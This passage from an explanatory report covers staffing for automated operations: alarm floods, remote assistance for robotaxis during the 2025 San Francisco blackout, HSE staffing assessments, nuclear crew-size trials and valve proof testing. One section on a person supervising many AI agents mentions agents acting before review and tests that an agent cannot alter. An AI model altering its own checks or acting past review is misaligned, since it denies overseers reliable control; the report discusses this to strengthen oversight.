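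Such a flood preceded the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. HSE's investigators found that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. If they shared the alarms equally, each had less than five seconds per alarm, which isn't enough to read it, work out the cause and act. A daily average can look acceptable on the day of an accident, because 275 alarms spread over a whole day would be within ISA-18.2's limit even for one operator.

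Alarm counts also don't measure how long each response takes. The eight invented waterworks would produce 192 requests a day, well below 300. Twelve sites would produce 288, still below 300, but the operator would have no free time. A company that uses these guides for staffing should multiply the number of alarms by the minutes each one needs, and look at the busiest ten minutes as well as the average.

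### Robotaxis and their remote staff

Robotaxi companies share human helpers across large fleets. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest public figures. In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, or about 43 vehicles per assistant.

These people don't watch the cars continuously. When a car's software can't determine what to do, it sends a question to an assistant, who looks at the information from the car and replies with advice. The software can reject that advice. Some of the 70 belong to a team that deals with collisions and emergency services.

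| Company | Vehicles per remote worker | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 43 | Calculated from Waymo's figures |
| WeRide, 2025 | 40 | Elektroniktidningen |
| WeRide, a year earlier | 10 | Elektroniktidningen |
| Pony AI | 20 | Elektroniktidningen |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 3 | Elektroniktidningen |

The figures for the two Chinese companies come from Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), a Swedish trade report based on a newsletter about the companies' investor calls. WeRide's ratio ranges from 3 to 40 vehicles per worker, which suggests that it depends at least as much on local conditions as on the technology. A company may also keep extra staff in a new city until it learns how often the cars need help. The newsletter focused on costs, since more vehicles per worker makes each ride cheaper to provide.

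None of these ratios is a measured fan-out. Waymo's figure of 3,000 cars covers the whole fleet, including those charging or parked, so each assistant has fewer than 43 moving cars. To calculate fan-out, an outsider would need to know how often cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he questioned refused to say how often their staff intervene.

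Waymo's figures set an upper limit on the average help per ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 705,600 minutes of work a week, and the company gives over 400,000 rides in that time. Assistants therefore spend less than 1.8 minutes on the average ride, even if they never pause. The average could be far lower, and a few rides could still need a great deal of help.

Remote staff at other companies may do more than advise. Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo told him that it had never used remote driving on American roads, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the agency's new rules, defines a remote assistant as someone who gives a car information, advice or a new goal, and a remote driver as someone who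 steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Someone steering one car can't safely help another, so a company that relies on remote driving during a crisis needs far more staff per car than it normally uses.

Remote assistants can also give wrong advice. The companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous guidance, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Markey's report doesn't connect that mistake with workload. Still, judging assistants only by how fast they clear the queue would encourage hasty answers.

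### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) reported to the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

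For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the whole period its cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it.

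Waymo points out that these stops include some caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This suggests that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but a small share of difficult crossings can still overwhelm the staff when every car in the area keeps reaching dark signals.

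In an invented example, a car normally runs for an hour between requests that take one minute each, so the formula gives a fan-out of 61. During a power cut, the car meets a confusing intersection every five minutes, and each request takes two minutes because the streets are jammed. The fan-out drops to 3.5. A power cut can reduce neglect time and increase interaction time for every car in the area at once.

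According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. Assistants who handle each car as a separate request may not see which one to move first.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how the delays affected emergency services. The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher who called Waymo was still on hold ten minutes later.

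Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's special line for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. A few people with no other duties could probably have handled that volume, about six calls an hour. The staff on that line may have been busy with the cars, or they may have answered but had no one to send. Either way, the city's calls and the cars' requests increased for the same reason, so Waymo could not count on one group of staff having time to help the other.

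Most of the city's reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending rides stops new trips, but cars already on the street still need help leaving. The city cautions that its staff were too busy to record everything, so its figures probably undercount incidents. It also cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, so the figures can't show exactly how much delay Waymo caused.

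Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports his view, because signals had been dark since noon and Waymo suspended the service almost an hour after requests surged. But the two can't be fully separated, because software determined when a car would request help and what it would do while it waited.

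More remote staff might not have prevented the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out the mobile phone networks that connect the cars to the staff. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, but even with no queue, staff can't help a car they can't reach. A company therefore has to decide what a car should do when it loses its connection, and a stop that is safe for the passengers may still block a fire engine.

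Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and staff can now mark a whole area as blacked out so that cars there ask for less help. This lets staff handle a problem shared by hundreds of cars with a single decision. It will help less in an emergency that nobody has prepared for, such as an earthquake that blocks roads and starts fires. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them.

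California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. From July, people who know the car's situation must answer emergency services within 30 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies must also report cars that get stuck in traffic lanes and need a human driver, and state whether several were stuck at once. These reports should eventually give better evidence about simultaneous failures, though they will leave out cars that wait ten minutes for advice and then drive on.

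A limit on response time is more useful than a fixed ratio of vehicles to staff. One person per 40 vehicles might be more than enough on a quiet night and far too few in a blackout, but a 30-second limit applies in both. The company still has to work out how many people it needs to meet the limit on its worst day.

### One person and many AI agents

The same formula applies to a programmer who gives tasks to several AI agents and reviews each one's work as it finishes. If an agent works for 30 minutes and its results take 10 minutes to review, one person can keep four agents busy. If a new model does the same work in 15 minutes and reviews still take 10, the fan-out falls to 2.5 because each agent needs attention sooner.

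The person can finish at most six reviews an hour, however many agents are running. If an organisation runs more agents than the person can keep up with, unreviewed work piles up, reviews get shorter or nobody checks some of the results. Making results easier to verify, for instance with tests that the agent can't alter, would raise the limit.

An agent's neglect time is easy to confuse with its 50% time horizon, a common measure of ability. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the agent completes half the time. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent is safe to leave alone for a working day, because it fails half the tasks of that length and may finish or go wrong within minutes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research up to August 2026, also distinguishes task difficulty from the time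 an agent can safely run unattended.

A long queue can be less harmful with agents than with waterworks, because an agent that has stopped to wait for approval usually wastes only time. An agent that keeps acting while its report waits is more like a waterworks doser that nobody has checked. Organisations can therefore give one person many more agents if the agents stop before any irreversible action and the person still reads each request properly.

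Agents can also need help at the same time for the same reason. Many may run on the same model, with the same instructions and tools, so one misleading document or faulty update could cause all of them to make the same mistake. Zhu and Cai list correlated failure among the drawbacks of using several agents together. A reviewer who sees 20 agents agree may take that as confirmation, even though all 20 could have made the same error.

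No one has established how many agents one person can safely supervise. The studies described earlier measured how often users interrupt an agent or how many errors reviewers find. A staffing ratio also depends on how long a reviewer needs to recall what each agent was doing, how many agents ask for help at once, and how the share of errors caught changes as agents are added. A company could measure these by giving the same staff two, four and eight agents in turn, planting the same kinds of error each time and recording what share they catch. If they catch a smaller share with eight agents than with four, the extra output comes with more undetected mistakes, even if nobody feels overworked.

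## Testing a smaller crew against the worst credible incident

Fan-out and average workload help managers judge whether a crew can handle an ordinary day. To test the crew against serious incidents, they can take one incident at a time and work out what each person on duty would be doing, minute by minute. Brabazon and Conlin designed a method for this. HSE published it in 2001, and it is still widely used.

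The method has two parts. In the physical assessment, a team of staff works out whether the people on duty could detect, diagnose and recover from a particular incident in time. In the ladder assessment, the team grades conditions that affect every incident, such as training and fatigue.

The method can show that a crew is too small, but it doesn't calculate the right number of people. A crew that passes can cope, on paper, with the scenarios the team chose. It may still be too small for a scenario the team left out, or larger than it needs to be. If a crew fails, a better alarm or a faster valve might solve the problem without adding people.

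### Choosing the scenarios

Brabazon and Conlin want the team to include the incidents with the worst consequences and those with the heaviest workload, which may be different. At the invented waterworks, an overdose does the most harm, but a power cut might keep the operator busier, with pumps to restart and alarms sounding across the site. The team should therefore also test an overdose that begins during a power cut.

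The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* (2004), a user guide to the method from a professional body for the energy industry, recommends describing each scenario in detail. One scenario might be set at 2 a.m. on a Saturday night in winter, with two operators overhauling a pump and the shift manager at the far end of the site. Otherwise, people can easily picture a weekday morning with engineers down the corridor. The team then varies the time and place to see whether the answer changes. The guide warns that assessing more than about ten scenarios for one plant can produce more information than anyone can use.

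The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery shows why normal running is a poor test of a smaller crew. The refinery had merged two console jobs into one to save money, and one operator was controlling three process units from a single console while one of them was starting up. Automatic controllers do much of the work when units are running steadily, but a start-up needs far more attention. Staff overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

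*Safe staffing levels* (Wright and King, 2020) reports that several key operators at Texas City had worked 29 to 37 consecutive 12-hour shifts. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that fatigue contributed to the overfilling. A headcount would not have revealed that fatigue, so a scenario should specify how long the people on duty have been working as well as where they are.

Wright and King also list common reasons organisations misjudge staffing. Some copy the numbers from a similar site and overlook local differences. Others watch the plant on an ordinary day, forget occasional duties, or time an experienced worker and assume a newcomer would be as fast.

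### Building a timeline

At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the doser at the hypothetical water treatment works starts adding far too much chlorine. The overdosed water will reach customers in 30 minutes.

| Step | Operator on site | Engineer on call |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Travel | 0 | 40 minutes |
| Diagnose the fault | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Isolate the overdosed water | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
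| Total | 17 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Compared with the 30-minute window | 13 minutes to spare | 27 minutes late |

If the engineer diagnosed the fault by phone while a colleague drove, the total would fall to 52 minutes. Better alarms or training could not make up for the travel time. Two minutes is an optimistic response time for someone who is asleep, and a winter road may lengthen the 40-minute drive.

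The operator on site can handle an overdose in time, but only if nothing else goes wrong. The operator would fail if every step took twice as long, for a total of 34 minutes, or if a power cut meant first spending 15 minutes restarting pumps, for a total of 32.

Teams often underestimate how long a response takes because they count only the action itself. The Energy Institute reminds them to include the time to fetch tools and get into position. Talking also takes time, and someone on the phone can't do much else. In its example of a leak, the fire service responds quickly but isn't ready to put out a fire until 54 minutes after the leak starts.

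The guide suggests moving markers around a plan of the site, so that the team can't put one person in two places at once. It also recommends drawing the lines of communication. In one example, the operators had only one channel for each link and no way to talk to the fire crews once the crews were on site.

Records of past incidents and timed exercises are better evidence than guesses made in a meeting. Brabazon and Conlin also warn against overestimating human reliability. Failing only once in 1,000 attempts at a complex task would be exceptional, so a team shouldn't assume that an operator will always get it right.

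### The eight decision trees

The team takes each scenario through eight decision trees of mostly yes-or-no questions, with branches that end in a pass or a fail. The first three cover detection, and the other five cover diagnosis and recovery. The table applies them to the operator at the invented works.

| Tree | Question | Operator on site at 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is someone always in the control room? | No; clearing a filter takes 20 minutes, so the alarm also goes to a pager |
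| 2 | Does the operator have work away from the console? | Yes, at a bench within earshot of the alarm |
| 3 | What else does the operator do while monitoring? | Answers the phone; the chlorine alarm repeats if missed |
| 4 | Does the operator need more information? | Yes, a one-page guide beside the console |
| 5 | Does the operator need help from anyone? | Not for a simple overdose |
| 6 | Who carries out the recovery, and is there time? | The operator, in 17 minutes |
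| 7 | Does the control room need to contact staff on the plant? | No, the operator works alone |
| 8 | What else must the operator do during the recovery? | Make a six-minute call, which raises the total to 23 minutes |

The operator needs the pager because there are only 13 minutes to spare. Without it, an overdose that began just after the operator left to clear a filter would go unnoticed for 20 minutes, raising the total to 37 minutes. After trying the method with HSE inspectors, Brabazon and Conlin changed the question about absences to ask for the longest time away instead of the typical time. If the average absence were five minutes, the original question would have missed this problem.

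A pager can fail, so the first tree also requires a back-up. Neither device helps an operator who has fallen while alone on site, so a strict assessor would fail the current arrangement as well as the proposed one. The managers can't use that weakness to justify the cut, and they should correct it whether or not they go ahead.

Communication equipment causes similar problems. According to the Energy Institute's guide, a failed base station is usually worse than the faulty radio handsets people tend to worry about, because it cuts everyone off. A second telephone line is no back-up if the person at the other end has only one. The institute also noted that the police could shut down mobile networks in an emergency, which should concern any organisation that relies on calling an engineer at home.

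In a trial of the method at a chemical site, the assessors used the trees to identify a problem with having a lone operator who was often out on the plant. A contractor who caused a toxic gas leak might run to the control room to report it and find nobody there. The gas could then spread beyond the site while he looked for the operator. Contractors had instructions to call site security instead, and two answered correctly when asked. The assessors still added a notice in the control room and a question to the weekly audits, because they couldn't count on everyone remembering.

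Current operators gave most of the answers in the trials. Other employees, including some who had worked in the control room a few years earlier, felt they were no longer close enough to the work to answer. Managers who fill in the trees by themselves are therefore likely to describe how the site is supposed to run rather than how it does.

### When the automation does not respond

Even when an automated system should respond by itself, for example by closing a valve, the Energy Institute wants the team to work out how the operator would learn of the problem and what would happen if the system had not responded. It accepts that the operator may not need to hear the alarm if the company can demonstrate that the automatic response will always work, but notes that in most cases nobody can be certain of this.

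Suppose the invented works installs the shut-off valve described earlier, and one night it sticks open. An operator who assumes it has closed may not check for ten minutes. Adding the usual 17 minutes gives 27, which leaves three minutes. The on-call engineer would still be far too late. With the valve, the night plan passes only when the automation works, so it depends entirely on how rarely the valve fails.

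Overdoses begin at night about once in 20 years. On the earlier assumptions, these arrangements would let one reach customers about this often:

| Night arrangement | Overdose reaches customers |
|---|---|
| Engineer on call, no valve | Once in 22 years |
| Operator on site, no valve | Once in 200 years |
| Engineer on call, valve that fails once in 100 demands | Once in 2,200 years |
| The same, but the valve can detect only 80% of overdoses | Once in 107 years |

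A team could reasonably accept the third arrangement but not the fourth, which is worse than having an operator. The trees contain no failure rates, so the team can't settle this from them alone. They show which assumption needs evidence, and engineers have to supply it.

Automation can also hide a fault until little time is left to respond. If a dosing pipe slowly blocks, the controller opens the doser further to compensate, and the chlorine reading stays normal. When the doser can't open any further, the reading begins to fall, and the operator learns of a problem that may be days old. The guide recommends considering how an operator busy with other work would detect such a problem early.

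The team should also consider times when the automation is out of use. The guide lists planned manual work such as inspection and repair, breakdowns such as a stuck valve or a lost data link, and emergencies including sabotage. A crew that is large enough when everything runs automatically may be too small when someone takes the controller out of service.

### Grading the organisation

The ladders cover ten topics, including awareness of the plant's condition, teamwork, fatigue, training, procedures and the management of change. Each ladder has rungs from poor to best practice, with a line marking the minimum acceptable level. The team starts at the bottom and stops at the first rung the site doesn't fully meet, so good practice higher up can't make up for a gap below.

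The bottom rung of the training ladder, for instance, is informal instruction by colleagues. The rungs above it are formal training for new operators, regular refresher training and individual development plans. The next rung requires anyone who covers the control room to spend a minimum time there each month, and the one after that requires regular practice of major emergencies. Suppose the on-call engineer at the invented works practises an overdose on a simulator every year but almost never runs the plant. The works stays below the rung for regular time in the control room, and the simulator sessions do not move it up.

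Another ladder concerns whether operators would start an emergency shutdown. They may hesitate because it costs a great deal of money, or because they feel they have to ask a manager first. At the invented works, waiting 15 minutes for a manager to answer the phone would use up all the operator's spare time.

Brabazon and Conlin cite a 1999 study by Jensen in which operators rated how well different activities kept them alert in the early morning. Splashing cold water on the face scored 54 out of 100, while passively watching a stable system scored 22. These ratings are opinions, not measurements of performance, but they agree with the laboratory findings on long watches.

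The Energy Institute added a ladder for automated plants. For the minimum acceptable level, a site must analyse how the system, including its operators, has performed in practice and show from this that its automation is reliable and available enough. A manufacturer's claim that a valve fails once in 100 demands would not be enough. To reach the highest rungs, a company must also consider operators' performance and well-being during design and keep reviewing the whole system afterwards.

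The method produces no overall score, although some managers at an industry seminar wanted one. Brabazon and Conlin left it out because strong results on some topics could hide a dangerous weakness in another. One delegate objected that the method was "very subjective and dependent on the auditor". This is a fair criticism of the ladders in particular, since two teams could disagree about whether a site fully meets a rung. An independent facilitator and written evidence reduce the problem but don't remove it.

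The trials covered two companies and only a sample of scenarios. They showed that staff could use the method and that it revealed real problems. They didn't test whether sites that pass have fewer accidents, so a pass is weaker evidence than a fail, which identifies a specific incident that the crew couldn't handle.

A full assessment costs little compared with most staffing decisions. The Energy Institute recommends a team of three to about ten people and allows about two hours for each scenario and one for each ladder, for a total of at least five days. At the invented works, six employees would spend 240 hours on it, at a cost of about $14,000 in wages, compared with the $250,000 a year the managers hope to save.

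The team has to run the test early enough to change the plan. If managers wait until just before the cut, they will have no time to act on the results, and staff may feel they are wasting their time. Brabazon and Conlin recommend assessing the existing arrangements first, then revising the proposal until it does at least as well. They also count new control software or a different shift pattern as a staffing change, because either can change the result even if the number of people stays the same.

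### Ways to pass without hiring

The on-call plan at the invented works fails by 27 minutes. The managers could shorten the response or lengthen the window.

| Change | Response time | Response window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 minutes | 30 minutes | Fails by 27 minutes |
| Motorised valve at the works isolates the water in 1 minute | 48 minutes | 30 minutes | Fails by 18 minutes |
| Engineer stays within 10 minutes of the works | 27 minutes | 30 minutes | Passes by 3 minutes |
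| Engineer logs in from home in 5 minutes and closes the motorised valve | 13 minutes | 30 minutes | Passes by 17 minutes |
| Works holds treated water for an extra hour | 57 minutes | 90 minutes | Passes by 33 minutes |

Each of these has a weakness. An engineer who must stay within ten minutes of the works all night will want more pay, and three minutes is too small a margin for an icy road. Control from home depends on a network connection that an attacker might also use. Stored water is the most robust choice because nobody has to act in the first half hour, but a tank costs money and works only if the overdosed water has to pass through it.

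When the people already on site have too much work, Wright and King suggest sharing tasks, removing unnecessary alarms, writing clearer instructions and dropping work that isn't urgent. At the invented works, a second person could make the six-minute phone call, perhaps someone the site's owner already employs elsewhere at night.

### Beyond the control room

A crew that can handle every emergency may still have too few people to maintain the plant. Wright and King criticise the 2001 method for concentrating on how control-room staff identify and respond to incidents. It isn't meant for maintenance or firefighting teams, and it doesn't necessarily allow for shift patterns, training or absence. Some of this criticism is too strong, since Brabazon and Conlin often had to assess the whole shift team and thought their method suited that. But an organisation can't use the method to work out how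 many fitters to employ.

Wright and King describe a wider procedure that the Energy Institute was developing in 2020. A company first lists its demanding activities, such as emergencies, peak production and commissioning. It then maps the tasks in each and chooses a way to assess them. Experienced staff can judge simple work, while a timeline suits physical tasks with a deadline. Complex mental work may need a formal workload rating.

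The company then adds the time people spend on other duties. If four people each spend 25% of their time on administration and similar work, the site needs a fifth person to cover the tasks. The company also adds supervisors and multiplies the result by the number of shifts. This produces a staffing baseline, a list of the posts and competences needed for safe operation. Finally, someone checks whether the assumptions about fatigue, skill and human error were realistic.

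One of their case studies resembles the invented works. A site that was closing down had cut the number of operators on each shift but still needed water at all times. If the normal supply failed, staff had one hour to fetch and connect hoses, start generators and pumps, and open an emergency valve. The assessors put each task on a timeline, checked that a competent person was free to do it, and listed the minimum posts the site had to keep filled. They used desktop exercises both to estimate the times and to check the result. A drill in the dark would have been stronger evidence, because a desktop exercise doesn't test how long it takes to move heavy hoses.

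A baseline also lets managers see gaps as they appear. In another example, a site with 200 safety-critical posts had 93% of them filled at the start of the year but only 85% by July, which left 30 empty. Managers can't tell from the percentage alone whether one of those posts belonged to the only person who could start the emergency pumps, so Wright and King also recommend counting the roles that only one employee can fill.

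### Crew-size experiments with nuclear operators

A timeline only predicts how a crew will perform, so Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau (2000) tested crews of different sizes directly in *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors*, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Companies designing new reactors expected to need fewer operators than the rules required, but nobody could observe those reactors because they had not been built yet.

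Eight crews of licensed operators from the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland took part. Four worked in Loviisa's training simulator, which represented a conventional plant. The other four worked in a laboratory at Halden, Norway, with a compact, computer-based control room that represented an advanced plant. At each site, two crews had the normal four people. The other two had three people each at Loviisa and two each at Halden.

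Each crew faced five emergencies lasting one to two and a half hours. A burst steam-generator tube, a loss of cooling water to the steam generators and a loss of outside power had clear symptoms, and the operators could follow familiar procedures. The other two, a coolant leak that also damaged instruments and a steam generator that overfilled quickly, were harder to diagnose. The researchers froze the simulator several times in each emergency to ask the operators about their workload and what the plant was doing.

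Small and normal crews were equally good at the most important tasks for controlling the emergency. The normal crews did better later, when they had to cool and stabilise the plant. The small crews had more work, and Hallbert and colleagues think these crews dropped tasks that seemed less critical. An organisation that tests a crew only until the immediate danger has passed could miss this later difference in performance.

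The effect of crew size on operators' understanding of the plant depended on the control room. In the conventional plant, the crews of four understood its condition better than the crews of three, whose understanding fell during the emergency and didn't recover. In the advanced plant, the crews of two did better than the crews of four. At their worst, the crews of four there answered questions about the plant only slightly better than chance. Hallbert and colleagues suggest that each control room suited the crew size it was designed for.

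This doesn't establish that two people are better than four, because with only two crews in each group, one unusually good pair could account for much of the difference. The observers who rated the crews could also see how many people were in the room. And the researchers treated results as worth discussing if chance alone would produce them up to 20% of the time, instead of the usual 5%, because wrongly concluding that crew size made no difference would be dangerous. But at that threshold, 20 independent comparisons with no real differences would still produce about four such results on average.

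Crews in the advanced plant also had more time to respond. In the scenario where the steam generators lost their water supply, the generators took about twice as long to dry out as in the conventional plant, and some safety systems started automatically. The extra time may therefore explain as much of the crews' better performance as the screens do. A company that buys modern screens for an old plant shouldn't expect the same benefit.

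The extra work fell mostly on the supervisor. In the crews of two, the supervisor also had to operate part of the plant, and reported a much higher workload than any other operator in the study. Both supervisors worried about keeping an overview while handling the controls and talking to the authorities. They also mentioned being left alone when the other operator went to check something. Short training may explain some of the workload, since the crews had only two and a half days to learn the Halden system.

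These results are milder than the loss of control that Brabazon and Conlin reported from simulator research, because the smaller crews kept up on critical tasks. The results still support testing each crew in its own control room instead of assuming that one crew size suits every plant.

### Approving smaller crews

US regulations set a minimum number of licensed operators for a nuclear plant, so a company that wants fewer has to persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that its design needs fewer. In 2021, after NuScale, which designs small reactors, had tested crews in a control room simulator, the Commission approved its plan for three licensed operators to run up to 12 reactors from one control room. The case supports a small crew for reactors that can cool themselves safely without prompt operator action, but it would be a poor argument for cutting the crew of an older plant.

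Aviation has been more cautious. Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot of a large airliner rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency could not sufficiently demonstrate that, with current cockpits, this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The concerns included the lone pilot falling asleep, becoming ill, or making mistakes that a second pilot would have caught.

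The resting pilot is only a few steps away, but somebody has to realise that the pilot on duty needs help, and a person who has just woken up may be slow and confused at first. A timeline for such a flight should include the minutes between the first sign of trouble and when the second pilot is alert enough to understand it.

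## Maintaining automated equipment with fewer people

The shut-off valve that might let the invented waterworks do without a night operator needs someone to test and repair it. So does the rest of the equipment the night plan depends on. With invented but plausible times, the extra work might look like this:

| Job | How often | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and calibrate two chlorine sensors | Monthly, 1 hour each | 24 |
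| Update the control software and check it afterwards | Monthly, 2 hours | 24 |
| Test the pager and the remote link | Weekly, 15 minutes | 13 |
| Check the standby batteries | Quarterly, 2 hours | 8 |
| Test the shut-off valve | Yearly, 4 hours | 4 |
| Total | | 73 |

The works would save 4,380 operator hours a year, far more than the 73 hours of maintenance required. But most of that maintenance needs an instrument technician, and the works may employ only operators. Skipping all of it would save about $4,000 a year in wages.

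The saving from cutting this kind of work appears in the first month's accounts, but the harm stays hidden longer than with other staffing cuts. If technicians stop cleaning the filters, the flow falls within days and somebody complains. If they stop testing the valve, the water keeps flowing at the right dose even if the valve has seized. A seized valve matters only during an overdose, which happens at night about once in 20 years.

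### How often to test a protective device

Suppose the valve at the invented works seizes without warning at a rate of 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years on average. Just after a successful proof test, the chance that it is broken is zero. The chance then rises almost in a straight line, and just before the next test it equals the failure rate multiplied by the interval. An overdose can come at any moment between tests, so the average matters, and the average of a line that starts at zero is half its final height:

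average probability of failure on demand ≈ hidden failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

When the works has no valve and only the on-call engineer at night, overdoses cost it $225,000 a year. The table multiplies this cost by the chance that the valve fails.

| Testing | Average probability of failure on demand | Yearly loss from night overdoses |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 0.01 | $2,250 |
| Every four years | 0.04 | $9,000 |
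| None for ten years | 0.09 | $21,000 |

For ten years without a test, the formula gives an average failure probability of 0.1, which is slightly too high because the chance of failure rises more slowly as time passes. The exact chance that the valve has failed after *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.02*t*), which averages 0.094 over the decade and reaches 18% at the end. Relying on an operator instead of a valve would cost the works $25,000 a year, so a valve that nobody tests for ten years is hardly better than the operator it replaced.

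If a test costs $1,000, testing every four years instead of every year saves $750 a year but adds $6,750 a year to expected losses. The combined cost of testing and expected losses is lowest with a test about every eight months.

The valve also has to be tested before an emergency occurs. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the rule of thumb that the number of emergencies expected between two tests should be far below one. The invented works averages 0.1 overdoses a year, counting both day and night, so yearly testing meets the rule. If the valve were tested only every ten years, the works should expect one overdose between tests, and staff might discover that the valve was broken only when an overdose happened.

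### Imperfect tests and slow repairs

The formula assumes that failures occur at a constant rate, that each test finds every fault, and that technicians repair faults immediately and correctly. Each assumption is more plausible at a well-staffed site.

Tests often miss faults. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* notes that staff can't test some components without destroying them, or others while the plant is running or without exposing people to danger. In HSE's worked example, a valve has 0.016 hidden failures a year, and the plant shuts down for a full test every four years. The valve's average probability of failure on demand is 0.032. Moving the valve part of the way every three months, which staff can do with the plant running, finds a little over half of the failures and lowers this probability to 0.015. Doing this every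 hour would lower it only to 0.014, because the remaining faults can still be found only by the full test every four years.

A test can also leave the device disabled, as the tests at Buncefield did. If one test in 50 at the invented works leaves the valve switched off until the next test, that adds 0.02 to the probability of failure, twice the 0.01 from ordinary breakdowns. Testing more often doesn't reduce that 0.02, because each test brings the same chance of a mistake. A hurried technician is more likely to make that mistake, so cutting staff can make the valve less reliable even if the testing schedule stays the same.

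Slow repairs also raise the probability of failure. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, compared four ways of doing this calculation for more complicated systems and got very similar results. Their case study assumes that repairs take 12 or 24 hours on average and that a repair crew is always available. A staffing cut can make that last assumption false without changing the calculated result, however precise the method. If the invented works takes three months to repair its valve after finding it broken, the probability of failure rises from 0.01 to 0.015, although staff know about the fault during those months and can arrange cover.

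Staff need to keep failure rate estimates up to date. A guideline from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, describes how offshore oil and gas staff should record failures, recalculate the failure rates and adjust the test intervals. If a site has no time to keep records, its test intervals will still depend on the manufacturer's original estimates.

### Sizing a repair team

Suppose the eight invented waterworks that share a control room also share a repair team. About 18 jobs arrive each week and take an average of five hours each, for a total of about 90 hours. A technician works 34 hours a week but spends perhaps 25 of them on repairs and the rest driving, fetching parts and keeping records. Five technicians can do 125 hours of repairs a week, and four can do 100.

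The table uses the same kind of queue calculation as for the shared operator, with one technician on each job.

| Team and weekly work | Repair time in use | Jobs waiting, on average | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five technicians, 90 hours | 72% | 1 | A third of a working day |
| Four technicians, 90 hours | 90% | 7 | 2 working days |
| Four technicians, 95 hours | 95% | 17 | 4½ working days |
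| Three technicians, 90 hours | Over 100% | Grows by 3 a week | Grows without limit |

Four of the five technicians can do all the work, but they would have so little idle time that one extra job a week more than doubles the queue. They also take longer to recover from a bad week. If a storm causes 100 hours of extra repairs, five technicians clear them in about three weeks, while four need ten.

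With three technicians, the backlog grows by 15 hours a week even though all three are busy all year. After a year it reaches 780 hours, more than ten weeks' work for the whole team.

Maintenance capacity depends on skills as well as hours. If only one of the four is qualified to test the shut-off valves, those tests stop whenever that person is away. The 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two people after the company had moved its engineers off the site. Wright and King cite the loss of on-site specialists as one reason staff failed to understand and control a major incident.

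### Which repairs can wait

A maintenance team with a backlog should rank jobs by the daily cost of delay divided by the hours of work. The expected loss at the invented works is about $616 a day while the shut-off valve is broken, so if the repair takes five hours, each hour of work prevents about $123 of loss a day. A leak that wastes $60 of water a day and takes an hour to fix comes second, and a broken storeroom lamp can wait for months.

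When a failure could harm people, ranking repairs by cost isn't enough. Each protective device awaiting repair needs a deadline and a temporary substitute. Someone must also review all postponed repairs together. For example, a pump or its back-up can wait for repair while the other works, but postponing both repairs leaves no working pump.

Several safety systems were out of service at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, on the night of 2 December 1984, when water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid. The reaction released about 40 tonnes of gas over the city. It killed more than 2,000 people almost at once, and estimates of the eventual toll run to many thousands more. Managers at the plant, which was run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary, had turned off the refrigeration meant to keep the tank cool. The scrubber, which should have neutralised escaping gas, was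 on standby, and the flare, which should have burned it, was disconnected because a corroded length of pipe needed replacing.

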